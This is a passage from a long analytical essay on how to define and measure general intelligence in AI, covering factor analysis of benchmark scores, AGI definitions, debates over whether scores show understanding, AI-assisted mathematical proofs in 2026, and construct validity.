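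However, the calculation assumes that training is the model's counterpart to a person's education. Someone could also compare training to evolution, which equipped people to learn quickly before they were born. The finished model would then be the learner, and the question would be how fast it picks up something new during a session. Chollet's framework allows either comparison because it distinguishes the system that learns from the fixed program that learning produces, and a language model can be both a product of training and a system that learns during a session. But he would still object that the finished model starts with far more knowledge than a newborn. He therefore recommends tests that require only what infants seem to know about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

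*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems justified. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and people hesitate because the child may learn faster while the adult can solve more problems now. Chollet, who doesn't claim that his definition is the only true one, wanted it to help researchers build more flexible systems. For that purpose, it is reasonable to ignore knowledge that a developer can simply add.

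### From correlated scores to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called $g$, lay behind all of them. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test:

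1. Give the same tests to many test-takers, and rescale the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance measures how spread out the scores are.
2. For every pair of tests, calculate the correlation $r$, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every correlation is above zero.
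3. Put the correlations in a square table, the correlation matrix, with one row and one column for each test.
4. Find the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the test-takers out as much as possible, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, $\lambda_1$.
5. Divide $\lambda_1$ by the number of tests, $K$. Each test has a variance of 1, so $K$ is the total variance, and the result is the share that the first component accounts for.

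If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, the eigenvalue is easy to work out:

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (K - 1)\,r$$

Five tests that all correlate at 0.5 give $\lambda_1 = 3$, so one component accounts for 60% of the variance. Five unrelated tests give $\lambda_1 = 1$, or 20%. The share is never zero and tends to be higher with fewer tests, so percentages from batteries of different sizes are hard to compare.

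A large first component shows that one number summarizes the scores well, but not that one ability causes them. Chollet compares the general factor to physical fitness. If people took athletic tests such as a sprint, a marathon and sit-ups, their results would probably all correlate, and a general factor of fitness would emerge. But fitness depends on the heart, the lungs, the muscles and much else, and it doesn't extend to every environment, since even a very fit person couldn't survive on Venus.

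The factor also describes a group of test-takers. A single model has only one score on each test, so there are no correlations to calculate. Researchers can say that a model scores high on a factor they found in a group, but they can't discover the factor by studying that model alone, however many tasks they give it.

### Krakauer's 39 models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with published scores on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all of five benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. All the correlations were positive, and the largest eigenvalue was 4.50:

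$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K} = \frac{4.50}{5} = 90\%$$

If the correlations were all equal, each would have to be 0.875 to produce an eigenvalue of 4.50. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

Given these correlations, a model that beats another on one of the five benchmarks will probably beat it on the rest, so the scores reflect something broader than a single test. But the correlations also mean that the five benchmarks come close to being one piece of evidence. Someone who already knows a model's competition mathematics score learns less than they might expect from its science score. The correlations also don't provide the evidence missing from the Microsoft study, that a model which solves one problem will solve a similar one, because they compare the overall scores of different models rather than one model's answers to different problems.

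Krakauer then divided the models by release date. For this he used four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models were specializing. Until early 2024, companies used much the same method, training larger networks on more text, and all the scores rose together. Then some companies began to train models to reason at length before answering, which helps more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts.

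The samples in the first and last periods are tiny, and Krakauer warns that the split into two factors after September 2024 is only suggestive. He checked the other results by shuffling the scores 10,000 times to see how large an eigenvalue chance would produce. The first component passed this check in every group he tested, and no second component did. The last group, with four models and four benchmarks, was too small to check. Its average correlation was 0.43. By the usual approximation, a single correlation of 0.43 among four models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98.

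Krakauer has somewhat better evidence of a decline before that. On the five-benchmark battery, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. He attributes the fall to real differences in how companies were building models, but it could also come partly from benchmarks becoming too easy. When most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, the small remaining differences are largely uncorrelated noise. Krakauer acknowledges that such a benchmark is useless for this kind of analysis.

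### What else could produce the factor

Steady progress would produce a general factor in benchmark scores even without any general ability. Phones sold in 2020 had better cameras, better screens and longer-lasting batteries than phones sold in 2005, so these qualities would correlate strongly in a sample covering both years. That correlation wouldn't show that phones have a general ability behind all three. Newer language models also tend to be better at everything, because their developers try to improve everything.

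Krakauer tested this explanation by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time explains some of the factor but probably not most of it. The correction can't remove every difference in resources, because a company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better on every test.

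Shared training data could also make a model's scores in different subjects rise together. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text that include history, chemistry and computer code. A model that learns from more of this text, or from a better selection, will improve in all three subjects. Similarly, students with more schooling tend to know more history and more chemistry, and this would be true even if the two subjects drew on separate abilities.

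Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores would correlate if each test drew on many small abilities and those sets overlapped. According to more recent theories, different abilities help one another develop. Krakauer separates the correlation, which nearly everyone accepts, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. For language models, a useful experiment would be to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. If extra training in mathematics alone also improved a model's reading of historical documents, that would favor a shared ability over shared training material as the explanation for correlated scores.

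Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and reduced the sample to 591 because many of the models were near-copies of one another. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The 66% figure doesn't mean that the factor was weaker than Krakauer's, because Ilić and Gignac used a different statistical model, which assigned some of the shared variance to a separate factor for knowledge and reading.

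They give several reasons why the factor might be stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired, so they can take very long tests, and long tests measure more reliably. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, since all were verbal or mathematical and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Larger models did better on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters. This could be because size brings general ability, or simply because larger models retain more of their training text.

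Ilić and Gignac therefore avoid calling the factor intelligence. Krakauer reports that they settled on "achievement", but their own term is "artificial general ability", and they say it is unclear whether the models show intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai go further in *Defining Intelligence* (2024). They think current evidence favors achievement, meaning expertise from training rather than success on problems that are new to the system. Ilić and Gignac illustrate the difference with Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman responded by proposing to test Watson on a new set of IQ questions written by experts. In the harder version of the test, Watson's programmers would not be allowed to prepare it for the questions.

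Gignac and Szodorai also define AGI as the variance that AI systems' test scores share. AGI in this sense does not measure how capable the systems are. A collection of very poor models would show it if those slightly better at arithmetic were also slightly better at reading. The definition is consistent and follows psychologists' use of "general intelligence", but it is very different from what companies mean when they announce AGI.

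### A score based on human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on a century of correlations between tests. The paper scores ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

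| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

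This approach combines breadth with a minimum level, and the scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a person. Abilities correlate in people, so an average gives a fair idea of each one, but GPT-5's total of 57% is a poor guide to nearly all of its abilities.

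Adding up the scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with zero for storing memories and full marks for everything else would get 90%. Whether that is as close to AGI as it sounds depends on what someone wants the system for. It could answer a lawyer's questions brilliantly but be unable to learn how the office works. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose equal weights to favor breadth, and nothing in the human data requires them.

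Roitblat has a more basic objection to giving machines tests designed for people. An intelligence test measures how much human intelligence a person has, on the assumption that they have some, but whether a machine has any is the point in question. For example, vocabulary is a reasonable sign of intelligence in children because they pick up words from experience at different rates, but it is little evidence of intelligence in a model whose developers chose its training text. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They can't remove it entirely, because they choose which abilities to test using a theory that comes from studying people.

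### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

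The results are impressive but uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In the same period, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. The AGI Society points out that an ability OpenAI has demonstrated across several systems isn't necessarily an ability of Astra.

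Proposed tests of general intelligence include Turing's game, the Wozniak Coffee Test, the Robot Student Test, the Nilsson Employment Test and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something its designers can't account for. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited these tasks in his reply to Huang, but he also signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which sets a different standard. The AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

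Astra is clearly general by Agüera y Arcas's notion of breadth, but so were models several years older. The evidence that it meets Simon's stricter version is incomplete, because the results mostly concern problems that people have already stated clearly and that a machine can solve at a computer.

The evidence is strongest for learning within a session. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it, and on most levels it needed fewer actions than a typical person. This result also fits Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in unfamiliar environments, although the games are a tiny sample of the environments in their formula. A critic who counts the training as practice could still call Astra an inefficient learner. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts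 disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI. He adds that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

The general factor can't show whether Astra has general intelligence, since it would only rank Astra against other models. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition could, but their paper has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If Astra, like GPT-5, can't store new memories, it can't score 100% under that definition, however well it does in mathematics.

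Aguilera Briones (2026) had found a similar split a few months earlier in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper examines which families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on human mental testing or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and judged the results, so the exact verdicts deserve limited weight. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games would also now considerably strengthen the case for AGI under definitions based on learning efficiency.

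Aguilera Briones also asks who gets to choose the definition, because a declaration of AGI can affect company valuations, regulation and contracts. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that such models run on. Their commercial interest doesn't make their claims false, but when a claim can be true on one definition and false on another, no one can show that it is wrong unless the speaker says which definition he means.

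## Is understanding the best explanation of the scores?

Brockman and Huang announced AGI without giving an argument for it. Seven months earlier, Chen and colleagues had published one in *Nature*, and it is still the strongest defence of inferring general intelligence from what language models do. They use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. For example, someone who wakes up to a wet street concludes that it rained, but would be much less sure after learning that a cleaning truck hoses the street down every night. Much of the dispute over their argument is about whether a language model's training, like the truck, could explain the evidence without the favoured hypothesis, which here is general intelligence.

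### The argument from ordinary standards

Chen and colleagues look for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't give an exact threshold. As Feser (2026) notes in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, they rely on clear cases to show how much is enough. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. In outline, the argument is:

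1. We decide that other people are generally intelligent from their behavior, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
2. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.
3. Current language models behave in ways that would be more than enough to convince us in a person's case.
4. So we should conclude that they are generally intelligent.

On this view, no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the paper, describes three tiers of evidence. A system reaches the first if it can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues thought that models had reached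 the first two tiers by February 2026, and that the third was irrelevant because very few people reach it.

They also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of people. This part of the case is convincing; nobody thinks, for example, that a historian who can't do calculus lacks general intelligence.

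The tiers are less secure because they rank tasks by how hard people find them. Someone who can solve PhD-level physics problems can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph, so we don't check. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, a model's success in the second tier is weaker evidence about its untested abilities than a person's success would be.

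### Four things that models are said to lack

Chen and colleagues answer several objections that language models lack something, such as a world model, which is an internal representation of how things are arranged and would change. They reply that having a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. But this reply assumes what a critic denies, since on the causal-model account good answers are only evidence of such a representation. In a comment on Daily Nous, Ali Hasan adds that the reply conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room argument and that Chen and colleagues don't address the conflict.

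Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies is better. People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence. This shows that a thinker doesn't have to move around to be intelligent, but not that a system could become intelligent without ever having had a body, since Hawking grew up with one that worked. Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks the serious version of the objection is about learning from an environment that responds to what one does, which doesn't require a human body. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues start from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then call it anthropocentric to count the human tasks that involve movement.

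A third objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle could surely understand its answers, but it is less clear that it would be generally intelligent. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues that in a really new situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. Another commenter, who has written reviews of this research with Raphaël Millière, replies that the lack of independent goals is probably a product decision. Companies want predictable systems, and researchers have already built experimental agents that set their own goals.

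The last objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. The two masters are equally strong, but we also assume that they play in much the same way, because both are people. If one had spent the ten years memorizing positions, and the tournament happened to use those positions, the same result would be weaker evidence of how well that player understands chess. The amount and kind of practice may not be part of intelligence, but they can change what a score is evidence for.

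### Children, crows and wax fruit

Grzankowski describes the background knowledge that supports the inference from performance to understanding in people and animals. Suppose a child watches a scene and correctly points to where someone will wrongly look for the cookies. In principle, the child could be a mimic with no grasp of other people's beliefs. Psychologists dismiss this possibility because evolutionary biology gives them good reason to think children's brains work much like adults', which surgery and brain imaging confirm. The best explanation of the child's answer is therefore the process that produces the same answer in an adult.

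A crow that bends a straw to hook food out of a bottle is a harder case. Researchers can vary the task to see whether the crow adapts, but a complicated, mindless routine might adapt too. Grzankowski again says that such a routine is less plausible because crows share some of their evolutionary history and brain features with people.

He argues that language models lack this support because they learned from a huge amount of internet text and run on silicon. He doesn't think intelligence requires a brain, and he allows that a model might have an alien kind of intelligence. But researchers would then need tests designed for it, and couldn't assume tests for children would work.

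A model's training text matters much more here than the fact that it runs on silicon. The text contains many of the tests, or others like them, along with discussions of the answers, which suggests how an unintelligent system could get the answers right. Running on silicon makes a model less like us, but it doesn't explain how such a system could do that.

Tim Maudlin makes a related argument in reply to Chen and colleagues. We can usually recognize fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes and that some might be on the shelves. Similarly, when a person answers well without a phone, we know that a human brain produced the answer, whereas when a computer answers well, we know that a large team of engineers built it to do so. Maudlin calls it sound reasoning to take such facts into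 account, because an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it would presumably have evolved in a similar way to us.

These arguments support different degrees of doubt. If Grzankowski is right, we lack a reason for confidence in models' understanding that we have in the case of children, which leaves the question open. The fruit example is meant to give a positive reason for suspicion, but it does so only to the extent that training is like making fake fruit, and developers train models to give right answers as well as plausible ones. If a fake apple were also nourishing and grew into a tree when planted, we would wonder whether it was fake.

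Either way, premise 1 of the argument leaves out that we rely on a great deal of knowledge about what is in other people's heads, even though we don't look inside them.

Feser goes further and denies that this is a question about the best explanation. Nobody considers real magic as an explanation for a Penn and Teller show, because we know that stage magicians' methods can only simulate magic. He thinks computers can likewise only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. But Penn and Teller know how their tricks work, whereas developers write the training procedure for a language model, not the procedures that the network learns from it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers do not understand why these systems succeeded. Feser could reply that no procedure on a computer could amount to intelligence,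 but that is close to Searle's conclusion, and an analogy with conjuring is not enough to establish it.

### When the standard is unfair to the machine

The defenders' best answer is that critics often apply a double standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar. A researcher might expect near-perfect accuracy from a network before crediting it with humanlike competence, but dismiss people's grammatical mistakes as slips. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs this kind of error with its opposite, anthropomorphism, in which people too readily see human traits in a model's output.

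Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of the bias. They call one "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability. A nervous student can fail an exam on a subject she knows well, and language models have their own obstacles:

- **The form of the question.** Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing grammar. They asked models which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they also checked directly which one the models considered more probable. The direct method often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.
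- **Unequal preparation.** In one study, people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received nothing. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
- **Too little computation.** A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out intermediate steps.
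- **Interference.** A small network trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face, can learn a general method and still make mistakes because answers it memorized earlier get in the way.

Missing information can have a similar effect. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter reports that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to published opinions, which give the official legal reasons but often leave out the judge's views on policy or politics. Another commenter on Leiter Reports replies that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence.

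Millière and Buckner warn that anyone who blames a model's failure on some limitation needs independent evidence of that limitation. A dispute about analogies provides an example of such evidence. Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat people at puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models were bad at. In support, they showed that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled puzzles when it could run code to do the counting.

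Millière and Rathkopf call the second bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model has no real competence at a task if it doesn't do it the way people do. Suppose a network learns a method of addition that works for any numbers but is unlike the one taught in schools. It would be odd to deny that the network can add. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on whether the method is general and flexible, so they would still deny it to a system that only looked up memorized sums. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since we know those best, but they treat the human version as a guide to what to look for and not as a requirement.

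This answers Maudlin's claim that a system must do something "appropriately similar" to what we do. He is open to the charge of chauvinism if the similarity has to extend to evolution and schooling, but he could agree with Millière and Rathkopf if it only means that the method must be general. Their work doesn't answer his main point, however, because auxiliary oversight concerns failures and the argument from benchmark scores starts from successes. A fair examiner can excuse a model for failing in an unsuitable format and still ask whether it passed because it had practised on similar questions.

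### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a single standard can give different verdicts on a person and a model. Suppose that anyone or anything that understands a subject has a 0.95 probability of a high score on a certain test. A person who doesn't understand the subject has only a 0.02 probability of a high score. For a model that developers trained on similar items, the corresponding probability is 0.5, because it could often get by on resemblance to what it has seen. If we start at even odds and see a high score, our new degree of belief that the test-taker understands is

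$$P(\text{understands} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + q}$$

where $q$ is the probability of a high score without understanding.

| Test-taker and test | $q$ | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary test | 0.02 | 47.5 | 98% |
| Model, ordinary test | 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Model, test that practice doesn't help with | 0.05 | 19 | 95% |

The first two rows have the same score and the same rule for interpreting it. Their verdicts differ only because a model that doesn't understand is more likely to pass than a person who doesn't. This is Maudlin's point, and it isn't a bias. Chen and colleagues could cite the third row in reply. If similar practice helps little on a test, the score is nearly as convincing for a model as for a person, even though the model is still made of silicon and has no evolutionary history.

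The example also clarifies the claim that evidence accumulates. If a model passes five tests, each with a ratio of 1.9, and the results are independent given whether it understands, the combined ratio is $1.9^5$, or about 25, and belief rises to 96%. But if practice on similar material would explain all five successes at once, the later tests add almost nothing and belief stays near 66%. Chen and colleagues therefore need tests that differ in their weaknesses as well as their subjects.

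Auxiliary oversight is a mistake about the other probability, the 0.95 chance that a model that understands will pass. Suppose a model fails the test in the third row. If the test suits the model, failure has a probability of 0.05 with understanding and 0.95 without, so belief that the model understands falls from 50% to 5%. But if an awkward format means that a model that understands would pass only 40% of the time, failure has a probability of 0.6 with understanding and still 0.95 without, so belief falls only to 39%.

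Starting from even odds is also a choice. Someone who starts at 10%, perhaps because no earlier machine understood anything, would reach 68% after a high score in the third row. Two people can therefore agree about everything in the table and still disagree about whether the model understands, though enough good tests should bring their estimates closer.

### What the critics claim, and what has changed

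Chen and colleagues' most prominent critics replied in *Nature* soon afterwards. In a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the conceptual claim that benchmark success, even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because different processes can produce similar behavior. They illustrate this with Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons. They also make factual claims about what current models can't do.

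The conceptual claim doesn't depend on how good models are, so no later result can refute it. But whether it holds up depends on what "sufficient" means. The claim is correct if it means that high scores don't guarantee intelligence, and Chen and colleagues could accept that, since they say that no single test is definitive. If it means that scores could never make intelligence the most probable explanation, the pigeon example doesn't support it. The example shows that one kind of success can be explained without intelligence, and a critic has to show the same for each new kind.

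Even at the time, some of the factual claims were stronger than others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a medical study in which models stayed accurate when important inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the data. This is good evidence that those scores came from something other than medical understanding. They also describe Loru and colleagues' experiment on news outlets as showing that models often matched human evaluators while using different criteria. The models did often match NewsGuard's experts, but the researchers compared the models' criteria with those of non-experts.

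Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite analyses, which they date to 2023, to show that models can reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. Much of the progress that Chen and colleagues were writing about came later. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Small productivity gains wouldn't show that models lack intelligence, because a company can fail to profit from a very intelligent employee.

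Other premises concerned mathematics and can be checked directly against results from 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed models' proofs for some Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They said that the proofs mainly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems were open because few people had tried them. This was a fair description of the first results. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls the problems solved in January "low-hanging fruit", and one of them had appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

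That description was no longer fair by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used a construction from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. According to Liu, many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for one of the field's top journals. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to find a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem.

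Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning and depend heavily on people to set up, evaluate and correct their work. Liu describes a system called Pharos that worked for 20 hours without human help and found a new proof of an already proved conjecture in algebraic geometry. Pharos runs on GPT-6 Astra, which did not find a proof without Pharos, even with expert guidance. The claim about long reasoning is out of date, at least in mathematics. The claim about dependence is still partly right, because people designed the software that organized the model's work into something like a research group.

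### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2023, Bubeck imagined a later model proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to $n$ can stray from a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026) explains its easiest version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*: the count is about what it would be if each whole number $x$ had a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than $\sqrt{n}$. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

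On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

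The title of Aaronson's post is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that implies they only recombine text they have seen. The proof is very strong evidence against the crudest form of that view. The model couldn't have retrieved the proof, because nobody had written it. The only other recent attempt, a 940-page draft that became public the same day, takes a different approach and still has problems. Random combinations of known steps also couldn't plausibly yield 17 million lines that all check, since Lean only reports whether a step is valid and doesn't choose which step to try.

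Another explanation, harder to exclude, is that much of the understanding was Alpöge's. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. He argues that AGI would have made the human guide unnecessary, but this doesn't follow, since generally intelligent people also need supervisors and colleagues. The guidance does, however, affect what we can infer about Claude, because the proof is evidence about a system that included Alpöge, Claude, Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years. Nobody has published an account detailed enough to show how much of the insight came from Claude.

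Results with less guidance are better evidence about the model itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of work and a set of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results were less reliable. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu reports that a checking agent found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints in one comparison.

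Famous successes also raise the problem of selection, as the Microsoft team's chosen examples did. A company could try thousands of problems and announce only those that happened to be easy for its model. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), thinks this worry doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. This is a good reply for that one problem, but it doesn't tell us how often models succeed.

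Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, measured this on a random sample. They took one conjecture from each of 200 recent mathematics papers and gave OpenAI's models up to three attempts, with no hints about the particular problem. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another instance of the same model accepted 84% of these, or about 105. If those solutions are all correct, the models resolved roughly half the sample, but no experts reviewed them.

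Many of the solutions were less impressive than the total suggests. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts used objects a specialist would try first. Some exploited a condition that whoever posed the conjecture had probably taken for granted, such as by offering the trivial group, which has only one element. The models sometimes added that they had refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", and in those cases they frequently suggested how to repair it. A mathematician who saw the point of the conjecture would do the same, so exploiting such a gap doesn't necessarily show that a model missed the point. The counterexamples from the third attempt, with the strongest model, usually needed a cleverer construction or a longer argument.

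Together, these results make it hard to argue that the models' success in mathematics comes mainly from practice on similar items. The problems were new, many came from a random sample, and experts had failed to solve some of them for decades. In the worked example, $q$ for research mathematics now looks much closer to 0.05 than to 0.5. A critic could still say that a vast search with no understanding found the proofs, but would have to explain how the search found them among so many wrong paths.

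This evidence is about mathematics, but Chen and colleagues draw a conclusion about general intelligence. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which didn't lead to much else. The comparison underrates Claude, which can also discuss a poem or write a business letter. But he is right that mathematics has an unusual advantage. A model can use Lean to check immediately whether a proof works, and nothing comparable exists for a medical diagnosis or a business plan. Models could therefore become far better at mathematics than at subjects where mistakes take longer to discover.

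The best explanation may also be a mixed one, that a model understands in some respects and not in others. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a cluster of related abilities, so the answer to their question is partly yes and partly no. The co-author of Millière's who commented on Leiter Reports thinks models have mastered some general forms of human intelligence and barely started on others, which may depend on a body or on emotional experience. A mixed hypothesis predicts both the proofs and the odd failures. It also makes a high score in one subject weaker evidence about other subjects, so researchers would have to make the case for understanding one subject at a time.

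## What a benchmark score measures

The case that a model understands a subject can be no stronger than the tests it relies on. A high score on a benchmark called "medical reasoning" may come from something other than medical reasoning. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability that people use it to measure.

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association in the early 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An employer who uses a block puzzle to choose workers only has to check whether good scorers turn out to be good workers. Construct validity matters when no single observation can settle who has the quality being tested, as with anxiety, intelligence or understanding.

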